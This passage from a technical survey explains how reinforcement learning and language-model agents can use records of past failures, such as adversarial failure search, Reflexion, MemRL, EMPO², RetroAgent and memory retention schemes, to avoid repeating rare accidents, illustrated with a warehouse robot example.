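In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used the failures of earlier versions of an agent to find rare failures of the final version. Over just under 300,000 episodes, they trained a simulated humanoid robot to stay standing. The typical final agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester who ran it for as many episodes as the training took would have a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

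Earlier versions fell much more often. For each training episode, the program recorded the starting conditions x, the training iteration θ, and whether the agent failed. It then trained a network, f(x, θ), to predict the probability of failure. To find a failure of the final agent, the program drew many possible starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

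Uesato and colleagues explain why old failures help with a simple case, in which the risk is a product:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g depends on the starting conditions and h on the version. Suppose an early version of the warehouse robot fell once in 100 trips and the final one falls once in 10,000, both mostly on wet floors. In 10,000 trips, the early version provides about 100 falls from which to learn that wet floors are dangerous, while the final version provides about one. The network may estimate h badly for the final version, but this doesn't affect the search because h doesn't change which starting conditions look most dangerous.

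The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, across five agents in each environment.

| Method | Simulated driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting conditions | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Starting conditions of past failures | found none | 10,000 |
| Predicted failures | 5 | 33 |

The search was a median of 198 times faster than random testing for driving and 3,100 times faster for the humanoid. With the predictor's training time included, it was 27 and 61 times faster.

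Repeating the exact situations in which earlier versions had failed worked much less well. It found no failures in one of the five humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to handle those situations but still had the underlying weakness. An exact list of old mistakes can therefore be less useful than a model that generalizes from them.

The predictor also helps measure how often an agent fails. The program tests risky starting conditions more often and corrects for this with importance weights. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, it needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

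In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues tried to find the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies saved during training. 36 of the policies never failed under random testing, so random testing couldn't rank those 36. Using the predictor, the researchers chose a policy more than three times as reliable as the one they chose by random testing.

The main assumption is that later versions fail in ways related to earlier ones. Version 60's return to the dock fits this well, but a new kind of mistake would not. The search also works only if failures depend on conditions that a tester can choose. Suppose the robot falls once in 10,000 trips, and only on the 1% of trips with a wet floor. Testing on wet floors would then find a fall after about 100 trips instead of 10,000. But if a wheel slips purely by chance, no choice of starting conditions makes a fall on the dock more likely than once in 10,000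 trips.

### Who uses the record

These results undermine one argument for the strong claim, namely that the information needed to learn from past mistakes no longer exists after training. A3C, DQN and PPO all produce this information, and another network can learn from it if a program saves it. But a standard agent has no mechanism for using it.

These studies don't show that an agent's own record can prevent a relapse like version 60's. In Algorithm Distillation, the transformer learns from the mistakes of other agents. After training, it responds to its own recent episodes, but its weights are fixed, so its context never contains a mistake by an earlier version of itself. In Uesato and colleagues' method, a separate network learns from the failures, and an engineer decides what to do about them. Ritter's and Goyal's agents use their own past experience, but the experiments measured task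 performance, not whether the agents returned to old dangers.

An engineer could train a predictor on the falls of versions 1 to 59, use it to assess each of version 60's trips in advance, and send the robot through the long aisle when the risk was high. Uesato and colleagues suggest a simpler option, adding the failures that the search finds to the agent's training. Either method could keep a later version from repeating an earlier version's mistake, but someone would have to add a memory and a way to use it.

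## Written memories in language-model agents

A language model can already use a memory, because it acts on whatever is in its prompt, the text it receives before it responds. After a failure, a program can ask the model what went wrong, save the answer, and add it to the prompt for the next attempt, so the lesson takes effect immediately without any training.

If a language model controlled the warehouse robot, its note after the fall might read: "Wheels slipped on the wet edge of the dock with a heavy load. When the floor is wet, take the long aisle." Episodic control would record the same fall only as a number, such as −100, for one action in one state. The note gives a cause, so the robot can tell when the danger applies, and an alternative, so it doesn't take the equally dangerous ramp instead. Later versions of the policy can also read the note, although their weights have changed.

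A language model can suggest a cause after a single fall because it has learned from its training text that wet floors are slippery and that the colour of a parcel rarely matters. A robot trained from scratch would need many falls to learn this. But general knowledge can also lead the model to a plausible explanation that is wrong.

### Reflexion and the idea of memory as part of the state

Most of these systems build on Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023. After an attempt, the model writes a short reflection on it, the program adds the reflection to the prompt, and the model tries again with the same weights. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests Reflexion in ScienceWorld, a text game in which the agent carries out school science experiments and scores between −100 and 100. A model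 with 7 billion parameters averaged −61.3 on its own and 17.1 with Reflexion. The benefit varies a lot between tasks. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 42.7% with Reflexion and 31.2% without it on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, but only 4.3% and 3.9% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

*Memento-Skills* (2026) gives a formal reason why a memory can help. The robot's state normally doesn't record that an earlier version had to give up the short cut. If the state also includes the memory, so that x = (s, M), two visits to the same corner become different states when the robot has fallen in between, and the Markov assumption holds again. The related *Memento 2* matches writing to memory with policy evaluation, which estimates how well the current behaviour works, and reading from memory with policy improvement, which uses those estimates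 to choose better actions. An agent could therefore go through the whole reinforcement learning cycle with fixed weights, provided its notes are accurate and it finds the right one.

*Memento-Skills* stores reusable skills in memory, each with instructions and code. After a failure, the program identifies the skill responsible and rewrites it. This changes what the agent does next time, but the memory then holds a corrected skill rather than a record of the failure.

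### MemRL: ranking notes by their results

A memory that recalls notes only by similarity can return one that looks relevant but doesn't help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMRL*, therefore give each note a usefulness value, which they update from experience while the language model itself stays fixed. Their method, MemRL, works as follows:

1. After each attempt, a language model summarizes what happened. The program stores the summary with a numerical encoding of the task and a starting value Q.
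2. For a new task, the program finds notes from sufficiently similar tasks and keeps the k₁ most similar. If it finds none, the model works without notes.
3. It ranks these by (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q, after putting both quantities on a common scale, and adds the top k₂ to the prompt.
4. When the attempt ends with reward r, the program updates every note it used: Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

A note about a failure can earn a high value if later attempts that use it succeed. About 12% of the notes with values between 0.9 and 1.0 came from failures. In one of these failures, the agent had taken the right approach but mistook a command's empty output for an error. Its note described the mistake and advised checking the exit status or the error log instead. The next 15 attempts that used the note all succeeded.

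In the experiments, agents attempted the same tasks ten times. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each method solved at least once, next to the success rate for one attempt without memory. MemP is an earlier memory system that stores procedures from past attempts.

| Tasks | One attempt, no memory | Ten attempts, no memory | Reflexion | MemP | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (BigCodeBench) | 48.5 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 60.2 | 62.7 |
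| Operating system | 67.4 | 75.6 | 71.4 | 74.2 | 81.6 |
| Database | 86.0 | 92.8 | 93.8 | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| Household (ALFWorld) | 27.8 | 46.2 | 35.8 | 45.6 | 69.7 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 35.7 | 52.4 | – | 58.2 | 61.3 |

MemRL did best throughout, and its lead was largest on ALFWorld, where a note has to be right for a long sequence of actions. Reflexion and MemP did no better on ALFWorld than ten attempts without memory.

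Some of these gains come from seeing the same task again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam to memorizing solutions, because its questions have little in common. When they froze the memory and tested it on new tasks, MemRL still raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 31.4% to 47.9%. On coding, the rate rose only from 48.5% to 50.8%, compared with the 59.5% MemRL had reached in the last pass over the repeated tasks.

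Fixed weights didn't prevent relapses either. On Humanity's Last Exam, an average of 4.1% of tasks went from solved in one pass to failed in the next, compared with 5.1% for MemP. The rate rose to 7.3% when the researchers removed the common scale and loosened the similarity threshold. Since the weights didn't change, these relapses must come from the choice of notes or from chance variation in the model's answers.

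#### What the usefulness value measures

The values correlate strongly with success (r = 0.86), partly because Q is a running average of the results of attempts that used the note. A note the program recalls only for easy tasks will get a high value whether or not it helps. To measure the note's benefit, the program would have to compare attempts that used it with similar attempts that didn't.

This matters for rare disasters, because almost every trip succeeds. If the robot's memory includes a note that recommends the short cut, a fall lowers that note's value, but further safe trips soon raise it again, as they do with the stored values in neural episodic control. The note about the fall stays in memory and keeps a high value as long as the trips that use it are safe. So the model may well receive both notes at once and have to choose between them.

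Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that the average of Q approaches the true expected reward, with an error that shrinks by a factor of (1 − α) at each use. They assume a fixed model, a fixed range of tasks and unlimited uses of the note, but a note about a rare event may get very few uses.

### EMPO²: training the weights and the memory together

According to Liu and colleagues, agents with fixed weights soon stop improving, because the same model keeps producing the same kinds of experience. Their method, Exploratory Memory-Augmented On- and Off-Policy Optimization (EMPO²), adds a memory to GRPO and trains the weights as well:

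1. After each episode, the current policy writes a one-sentence tip about what it learned and how far it was from finishing the task. The program stores the tip with the score, and in the published examples the tip also includes a specific action the agent took.
2. In about a quarter of training rounds, the program looks up tips at every step and adds up to ten of them to the prompt.
3. After two-thirds of these rounds, it removes the tips from the prompt before the update. The model therefore learns to take the actions that worked with the tips, but without needing to see them. After the other rounds, the tips stay in the prompt during the update.

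In one case, an agent has to turn on a red light bulb, and the instructions tell it to focus on the bulb first. It tries this in a hallway that contains no bulb, fails, and scores −100. Without memory it tends to repeat the mistake, but when given a tip that the bulb isn't in the hallway, it goes to the workshop.

Removing the tips makes the update off-policy, since the model that chose the action had information that the model in training lacks. This could make training collapse, so EMPO² ignores any token to which the model without tips gives a very low probability. It also adds a small reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

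In ScienceWorld, the trained model averaged 75.9 on unseen versions of the tasks, compared with 33.2 for GRPO. On the WebShop benchmark, a simulated online shop, it bought the right product in 76.9% of cases, against 66.1% for GRPO. However, GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares attempts at the same intermediate states, reached 75.2% without a memory. The 1.7-point gap between GiGPO and the trained model is smaller than the variation between runs.

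Some of the gain comes from the reward for unfamiliar states. When Liu and colleagues removed it, learning levelled off at a lower score on the task they tested. The memory also seems to contribute, because removing either kind of training with tips made the results worse. Using the memory took up about 19% of the time spent collecting experience in rounds that used it, but on one task EMPO² still learned much faster than GRPO for the same training time.

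#### The worst failures come last

The published code selects tips with a similarity above 0.5, then takes the ten with the highest scores. This works well early in training, because nearly all the tips are about failures. Later, tips from better attempts fill the ten places. Once the robot had made ten safe trips past the dock, it would no longer see the tip about its fall. This resembles the problem with storing only the highest return in episodic control, although here the tip stays in memory until the program deletes it. That happens fairly soon, because each memory holds 1,000 tips and the program deletes the oldest.

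The test scores come from the model without its memory. This is an advantage if the aim is a model that works without extra components, but a weakness for rare dangers, because the correction is stored in the weights, where later training can undo it.

### RetroAgent: a lesson and a measure of progress

RetroAgent also trains the weights with GRPO, but it gets two things from each failure: a written lesson and a score for how much of the task the agent completed. It works as follows:

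1. The agent attempts each task several times, half of them with recalled lessons in the prompt and half without.
2. After each attempt, the model estimates how much of the task it completed, from 0 to 1, predicts whether it succeeded, and writes a lesson.
3. The program stores the task, the lesson, the full trajectory, whether the attempt succeeded, a usefulness value and a count of how often it has recalled the lesson.
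4. The attempt earns an extra reward if its estimated progress exceeds the highest average success rate the agent has reached on that task in earlier rounds.

The extra reward helps when every attempt in a group fails. If the agent has never succeeded at a shopping task, an attempt that finds the right product but doesn't buy it might get an extra reward of 0.6, while one that makes no progress gets 0. The advantages are then no longer all zero, so the model can learn from the better failure.

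To choose lessons, the program discards those from dissimilar tasks and ranks the rest by

α × similarity + (1 − α) × (u + √(ln N / n))

where u is the usefulness value, N is the total number of recalls and n is the number for this lesson. The square root is a bonus for lessons that the agent has rarely tried. After 1,000 recalls in total, a lesson with 5 recalls gets a bonus of 1.18 and one with 50 gets 0.37. Since u lies between 0 and 1, the bonus can easily outweigh it.

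This record of a failure is the fullest of the three because it includes the whole trajectory, but it omits the policy version and doesn't link the failure to what the agent did differently afterwards. RetroAgent and MemRL also compare tasks by their descriptions, while EMPO² compares the current situation at each step. The warehouse robot gets nearly the same instruction for every trip, so a similarity search on the instruction couldn't pick out the record of the fall when the floor is wet. If the robot stored a lesson from each of 10,000 trips, the bonus would spread recall across them, and the robot would rarely see the relevant one.

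#### Where RetroAgent's gains come from

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best version of RetroAgent beat GRPO by 18.3 percentage points on ALFWorld (95.6% against 77.3%), 15.4 on WebShop, 27.1 on Sokoban and 8.9 on the puzzle game MineSweeper. It beat GiGPO, a stronger baseline, by only 4.8 points on ALFWorld, where GiGPO reached 90.8%, but by 16.4 on Sokoban.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on WebShop. All rows except the first use discounted returns, and each figure is an average over three runs.

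| Training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9 ± 1.2 |
| GRPO with discounted returns | 74.7 ± 2.7 |
| With reward for progress | 79.7 ± 3.1 |
| With lessons recalled by similarity | 70.1 ± 5.5 |
| With lessons recalled by similarity and usefulness | 69.5 ± 8.7 |
| With lessons recalled by similarity, usefulness and bonus | 78.6 ± 1.6 |
| Full RetroAgent, reflection not trained | 78.9 ± 3.6 |
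| Full RetroAgent, reflection trained | 82.3 ± 1.6 |

About half of the 15.4 points comes from discounting the returns, which does not involve memory. The written lessons alone add another 3.9 points, but only with the bonus. Without it, the program kept recalling the same few lessons. With the simpler recall rules, the average was lower than without lessons, though the runs varied widely.

When the researchers took the lessons away at test time, the best version's success rate fell from 82.3% to 77.1%. The model had therefore absorbed much of the lessons' benefit into its weights, but it still relied on having them for the rest.

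### Do agents learn more from failures or successes?

Unlike the earlier results, *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the value of failures separately from that of successes, using a fixed model. After each task, the agent judges for itself whether it succeeded and writes up to three short lessons about why its approach worked, or about what went wrong and how to prevent it. For a new task, the program recalls the lessons from the most similar earlier task.

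On 187 online shopping tasks, they tested memory built from successes alone, then memory built from both successes and failures. They did the same for two other systems: Synapse, which stores whole attempts, and AWM, which stores general workflows. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The same model without memory solved 39.0%.

| Memory | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
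| Synapse | 40.6 | 41.7 |
| AWM | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5 | 49.7 |

Successes account for 7.5 points of ReasoningBank's gain, and failures add another 3.2 points, or about six tasks, which is a small basis for a general claim. AWM performed worse when failures were included, which suggests that failures need to be turned into advice before they are useful. Otherwise, an agent may copy the stored mistake.

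In RetroAgent, lessons from failures were about as good as lessons from successes. When the agent could compare an attempt with one that had the opposite result, GPT-4o, a larger language model, rated 20.1% of the lessons from failures and 17.6% of those from successes as highly useful.

ECHO (2025) rewrites a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. If the robot was looking for one shelf and found another, it can save the route to the shelf it found. This makes many ordinary failures useful, but it works poorly for catastrophes. After falling off the dock, the robot would save a way to reach the floor below, when it needs to learn to avoid the edge.

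### More attempts, or more training, instead of a memory

Writing and reading notes takes computation that the agent could use for further attempts. MemRL solved more tasks in ten passes than the same model did in ten independent attempts, by 4.4 to 23.5 points. But each pass used more computation than an independent attempt, because the model also had to write summaries and read longer prompts, so the comparison matches the number of attempts but not the amount of computation.

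With ReasoningBank, memory raised the success rate on the shopping tasks more than extra attempts did. Without memory, the rate rose from 39.0% to 42.2% when the model made five attempts and picked the best. A single attempt with memory reached 49.7% and took an average of 6.1 steps instead of 8.2, which offsets some of the extra computation that memory requires. Five attempts with memory reached 55.1%. The gain from extra attempts was small partly because the model had to recognize its own best attempt.

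Retrying works much better if the environment reveals which attempt succeeded. On WebShop, a model trained with plain GRPO solved 66.9% of tasks in one attempt and 97.1% within three. RetroAgent solved 82.3% in one attempt and 99.0% within three, so two further attempts reduced its lead from 15.4 points to 1.9. For tasks that the agent can safely repeat, a memory may therefore save only a few attempts. But the robot can't undo a fall by trying again, and each further trip across the dock is another chance to fall.

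The claim that agents with fixed weights soon stop improving is plausible but hard to test in isolation. In ScienceWorld, EMPO² scored far higher than Reflexion, but it also had a different memory and a reward for exploration. That comparison did not include MemRL, which has a better rule for recall than Reflexion. On ALFWorld, MemRL solved 50.7% of tasks in its last pass with GPT-4o-mini, while the smaller Qwen model reached 77.3% after plain GRPO training. Training seems to work better than written memories alone on this benchmark, though the two experiments used different models and set-ups.

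The benefit of notes also seems to depend on the model that uses them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which MemRL had a success rate of 21.4% on ALFWorld with the Qwen model. The same model scored 16.9% with no help and 31.2% with a prompt that made it reason before each action. This is a reason not to expect MemRL's large gain on ALFWorld to carry over to other models, though it isn't a failed replication, because the model and probably other details differ from the original experiment.

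### Is the written cause correct?

A lesson can be wrong because the agent misjudged whether it succeeded, described something that didn't happen, or described the events correctly but blamed the wrong one.

Agents often misjudge whether they succeeded. ReasoningBank's model judged its own results correctly only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy, performance was similar between 70% and 90% accuracy and best at 100%. This suggests that much of the benefit of written memories doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis. General advice, such as checking all the search results, helps whether the last attempt succeeded or failed.

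Invented details are less common. GPT-4o flagged them in 8.8% of RetroAgent's lessons from failures when each lesson was based on a single attempt, and in 3.8% when it was based on comparing a failed attempt with a successful one. For lessons from successes, the figures were 15.1% and 11.9%. GPT-4o can make mistakes, and a lesson without invented details can still give the wrong cause.

One of EMPO²'s published tips appears to advise the agent to skip a step it needs. The agent had to make green paint and then focus on it. After an attempt that scored 80, it wrote that it had made the paint but that the "focus action was unnecessary", although the instructions required that action. The program puts the tips with the highest scores first, so this one would rank above the tips from worse attempts.

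Training can improve an agent's judgement of its own attempts. Without trained reflection, RetroAgent judged its attempts less and less accurately as its policy improved, while in the trained version accuracy recovered after an early dip and then rose. But the training rewards the model for correctly predicting whether it succeeded, not for correctly identifying why. More accurate predictions also don't guarantee better lessons. A trained version that compared pairs of attempts predicted most accurately but solved only 77.1% of the WebShop tasks, compared with 82.3% for the version that looked at one attempt at a time.

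The direct way to check a suspected cause is to change it and see whether the result changes. An agent in a text game can do this easily by repeating the attempt without the suspected action. To run the same test, the robot would have to drive onto the wet dock again, perhaps thousands of times.

Usefulness values can't replace such a test. Suppose the robot wrongly blames a fall on the colour of the parcel and writes: "Fell off the dock with a blue parcel. Take the long aisle with blue parcels." The robot follows the note and doesn't fall, so the note's value rises towards its maximum. It keeps using the dock with parcels of other colours and almost never falls. The note will look reliable until the robot crosses the wet dock with a red parcel and falls.

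## Design choices that remain unsettled in episodic memory

If the robot's memory held a recording of the trip as well as the note about the blue parcel, an engineer could notice the wet floor in it. Designers would then have to decide how much of a trip to keep, what to delete when the memory is full, and how strongly one fall should influence the robot. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but hardly ever on rare accidents.

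### What to store

The smallest record is a single number for each situation, as in episodic control. The robot can act on that number, but nobody can use it to work out why the robot fell. A written summary gives a cause, but only one its author thought of. A complete recording of the trip would let someone look for other causes later.

Murphy and colleagues propose a compromise, a memory from which a program can reconstruct an episode without having stored every image. It works as follows:

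1. One network identifies the objects in view, and another identifies the relations between them, such as a parcel lying on a tray. The descriptions stay the same when the robot sees an object from a different angle.
2. A working memory holds the current objects and relations, which together make up the agent's belief about its surroundings. An object stays there for a while after it goes out of view.
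3. Whenever the belief changes, the program adds the change to a list in order of time.
4. An index lists every object the agent has seen, with the times at which it entered and left the working memory.

When the robot sees a puddle, the program can look up the time of an earlier puddle in the index and use the list to rebuild everything the robot believed at that moment. It can then step forward to the fall or back to the turn onto the dock. It can also search with an incomplete description, such as a puddle of any size. Because the index is sorted, the program doesn't have to scan the whole memory.

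Beliefs change more slowly than images, so a list of belief changes takes up less space than the images themselves. If a trip produced 10 megabytes of images and 10 kilobytes of belief changes, 110,000 trips would need 1.1 terabytes for the images but only 1.1 gigabytes for the changes. However, the list would omit anything the networks failed to recognise, such as a thin film of water, which a better network could still find in the images. The proposal also depends on networks that separate an object's features cleanly, and Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that this is an open research problem. They had built only part of the system and reported no measurements.

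Their list contains times but not policy versions. An engineer could match times to versions if the training program logged when each update happened, but storing the version number is easier and takes only a few bytes. The version number doesn't show how much the robot's driving has changed, so the program should also store the probability of each action.

The correction needs its own entry, such as "Version 10 fell at the dock. By version 20, the probability of turning onto the dock had dropped from 0.8 to 0.02, and there were no falls in the next 100,000 trips."

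### What to keep when the memory is full

Suppose the memory holds 10,000 trips, and the robot falls on one trip and then makes 100,000 safe ones. A memory that keeps only the newest trips, as DQN's buffer does, loses its record of the fall after the first 10,000 safe trips.

Reservoir sampling instead gives every trip so far the same chance of being in the memory. Once the memory is full, the program stores trip number t with probability 10,000/t, replacing a random stored trip. Each new trip therefore has a 1/t chance of replacing the fall. The fall's chance of surviving until trip T is the product of (1 − 1/t) over all the trips since the memory filled, which is 10,000/T.

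Young, Sutton and Yang (2018), in *Integrating Episodic Memory into a Reinforcement Learning Agent Using Reservoir Sampling*, extend this by giving each stored state a weight w. If the memory has room for only one state, the chance that it contains state i is

wᵢ / (sum of the weights of all states so far)

When the memory has more room, the chance that it holds a particular set of states is proportional to the product of their weights. The table applies both methods to the fall, and the last column assumes the fall has 100 times the weight of an ordinary trip.

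| Trips so far | Newest only | Uniform reservoir | Weighted reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 100% | 67% | 99.5% |
| 20,000 | 0% | 50% | 99% |
| 110,000 | 0% | 9% | 91% |
| 1,010,000 | 0% | 1% | 50% |

These figures assume the program samples whole trips. If it sampled single steps instead, each of the last 30 steps before the fall would have a 9% chance of still being in memory at trip 110,000. On average, fewer than three would remain, too few to show how the fall happened.

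In Young and colleagues' agent, a network learns to assign a weight to each state when the agent visits it. If the agent later recalls the state and then does better than expected, training raises the weight for similar states. They tested the agent in a corridor of ten states, where some states gave a true hint about a choice at the end and others gave a random hint. The agent learned to keep the true hints and made nearly perfect choices after about 25,000 episodes, or about 50,000 when it had two choices to make.

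The robot would get a much less helpful signal. When it recalls the fall, it takes the long aisle, which usually earns it one point less than the short cut, so most updates would lower the weight of that memory. The benefit of remembering would show up only when the robot failed to recall the fall and fell again. For rare accidents, a designer would probably have to set the weight by hand.

A simpler rule is to keep the trips with the worst returns, so the fall stays until 10,000 worse trips replace it. But a memory of only bad trips can't show how often the same route was safe, and if a faulty sensor once reported an enormous penalty, that trip would stay in memory. Keeping the most surprising trips would preserve the first fall, but it would also preserve lucky trips, and each trip's surprise would depend on the predictions of the policy version that made it. A designer could combine the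 rules by reserving 1,000 places for the worst trips and 9,000 for a random sample. The program could also count each version's trips on each route, which takes almost no space.

*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) mentions another option, a memory for language agents in which old records fade unless the agent keeps returning to them. Like the deletion rule in neural episodic control, such a memory would protect the record of the fall if the robot often passed the dock, but not the record of an accident in a storeroom it enters once a year.

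### When the warehouse changes

If an engineer builds a railing along the dock, the record of the fall is still accurate, but the danger is gone. A robot that doesn't take the railing into account will use the long aisle forever.

Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents can replace outdated information. In their Endless T-Maze, a sign at the start of each corridor shows whether to turn left or right at the end, and it applies only to that corridor. With one corridor, the agent only has to retain the sign, but with several it has to replace the old sign with the new one each time.

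The table shows the share of episodes each agent completed correctly when corridors varied in length up to 10 steps. The last row is the calculated result of guessing at every junction.

| Agent | 1 corridor | 3 corridors | 5 corridors | 10 corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with an LSTM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fast and Forgetful Memory | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stable Hadamard Memory | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
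| GTrXL, a transformer | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Fast and Forgetful Memory lets old information fade gradually, while Stable Hadamard Memory learns what to strengthen or weaken. Both retained a single sign well but failed when they had to replace it. The transformer did about as well as guessing throughout, so its low scores don't show a specific problem with replacement. Predictable timing made the task easier. When every corridor was 5 steps long, Fast and Forgetful Memory completed all its episodes, even with ten corridors.

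Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute the LSTM's success to its forget gate, which learns when to discard information. A recurrent network without gates did much worse, which supports this explanation. But in the simplest version of a second task, where the agent had to find a coloured cube, the LSTM succeeded only 52% of the time, while the other three memories always succeeded. Every agent scored zero on the harder versions, which had three cubes that sometimes jumped to new positions, so the agent had to update some positions and keep others.

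These memories last for a single episode, and in the maze the newest sign is always right. In the warehouse, a safe trip after a fall doesn't show that the danger has gone. A robot that falls on average once in 10,000 crossings has a 5% chance of making 30,000 safe crossings in a row even if the dock hasn't changed. It would therefore need about 30,000 safe crossings to be fairly confident that the dock had become safer, but it can't gather that evidence if it avoids the dock.

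Seeing a railing, or being told about one, is much better evidence. With a dated memory, the robot can add the railing as a new event and keep its record of the fall. If somebody later removes the railing, the robot still has the record of why the dock was dangerous.

### When the agent changes

A recorded return can become out of date, or stale, even if the warehouse stays the same, because it depends on what the agent did after the recorded action:

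return from the turn = reward for the turn + later rewards under the version that made it

Suppose version 10 drives fast along the dock, gains 1 point per crossing and falls once in 10,000 crossings. With a penalty of 20,000 points per fall, it averages 1 − 2 = −1 point per crossing. Version 35 drives slowly, gains half a point per crossing and falls once in 100,000 crossings, so it averages 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. If version 35 relied on version 10's returns, it would avoid the dock, even though that route is now slightly better than the long aisle.

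The opposite mistake is worse. If the robot relied on version 35's safe crossings and then started driving fast again, it would lose an average of 1 point per crossing and eventually fall.

A program that stored only the return can't correct it for later changes in its behavior. If it stored the steps, it can combine the reward for the turn with current estimates of what follows, as DQN does. If it also stored the action probabilities, it can check whether the current version would still drive the same way after the turn. If version 10 sped up with probability 0.9 and the current version does so with probability 0.01, the fall is weak evidence of what would happen to the current version after the same turn.

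Giving records less weight as they age is simpler, but it can underweight the wrong ones. When version 60 of the agent relapses into driving like version 10, the oldest records may be the most relevant.

### Whether to summarize

A language model with records of 110,000 trips can't read them all at every corner. Many systems therefore turn records into general lessons, a step called consolidation, and revise the lessons after each task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that repeated revision can make a model fail at problems it could already solve.

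ARC-AGI Stream is a series of puzzles in which the model has to work out a rule from examples. Without memory, the language model GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set. It then went through the same puzzles again with the correct solutions and updated its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of them. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the main text gives it as the accuracy.) When the model instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the damage came from revising the lessons one puzzle at a time.

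The researchers repeated the test ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. By then, the model had failed to solve 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. Chance may account for some of those 13, because ten new runs without memory might also have missed a few, but it can't easily explain the drop from 55.1% to 38.5%.

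#### How lessons go wrong

One cause was that the model often merged lessons from different types of puzzle when it had to consolidate eight new examples at every step. When it could choose what to keep, it stored examples of all six types, but only after it had seen 568 examples.

Lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied. In a household task that required cleaning an object before putting it away, lessons from tasks without the cleaning step misled the agent. Similarly, a note about heavy loads on a wet dock could become general advice to avoid docks. Lessons drawn from puzzles that were too similar worked on those puzzles but failed on simple variations.

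To find out which part of the process did the damage, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what the model could do when it updated its memory:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
| Add or delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the original attempts, with no lessons | 76.6 |

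Rewriting lessons caused much of the harm, and new lessons were also worse when written with the old ones in view. Even the best way of writing lessons performed worse than keeping the original attempts.

Stronger models had the same problem when they managed their own memories. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and fell to 48%, which was still better than without memory. Some decline from a peak is expected anyway, since the peak is the highest of several noisy scores.

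Keeping the original attempts sometimes works better than reducing them to lessons, but not always. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini solved 54% of the tasks without memory, 90% with all the original attempts in its prompt, and between 58% and 85% with lessons. On AppWorld, where agents use simulated phone and computer apps, lessons gave the best result for two of the four models. These experiments put the whole memory in the prompt, but the robot couldn't fit 110,000 trips in one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that a growing memory will eventually need some summaries.

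A reasonable compromise is to keep the original trips, write each summary from them rather than from an earlier summary, and link it to the trips it came from. If the advice about docks looks too broad, the program can reread the record of the fall and rewrite the advice.

### How recall should affect the next action

Once the robot has recalled the fall, the program can use it in several ways, and each fails differently.

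| Use of the recalled fall | If the policy has drifted back to the dock | If a railing has made the dock safe |
|---|---|---|
| Veto the turn | Stops the robot | Keeps the robot off the dock for good |
| Subtract a penalty from the turn's value | Stops the robot if the penalty is large enough | Lets the robot return if the gain is large enough |
| Use the fall as a training target | Helps only if training includes the dock | Trains the network to avoid a safe route |
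| Add a note to the prompt | Helps if the model follows the note | Lets the model consider the railing |

A veto makes sense when a fall would destroy the robot, as long as the robot always has another permitted action. For smaller accidents, a penalty lets the designer weigh the danger against the benefit.

The memory can also choose actions directly. *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (Rawlinson and Kowadlo, 2026) describes an agent with a fast memory that learns the value of each action but doesn't generalize. When the agent encounters something new, it uses a language model with fixed weights to describe what it has encountered in familiar terms.

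In Rawlinson and Kowadlo's simulation, the agent is a mouse that meets animals, plants and other objects. It can ask whether an object smells tasty or is coming towards it, and then decide whether to eat it, hide or run away. They report that the agent learned about new objects from a few examples without disturbing what it already knew. In the warehouse, such an agent could link the fall to "wet floor, open edge, heavy load" without changing its estimates for dry docks, but only if it asked about the floor.

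#### Avoiding too much caution

Suppose the robot falls the first time it ever crosses a dock. If it uses only its own record, it will estimate the chance of a fall at 100%. A standard remedy is to include what the designer already knows, in the form of imaginary earlier crossings:

estimated fall rate = (falls + a) / (crossings + a + b)

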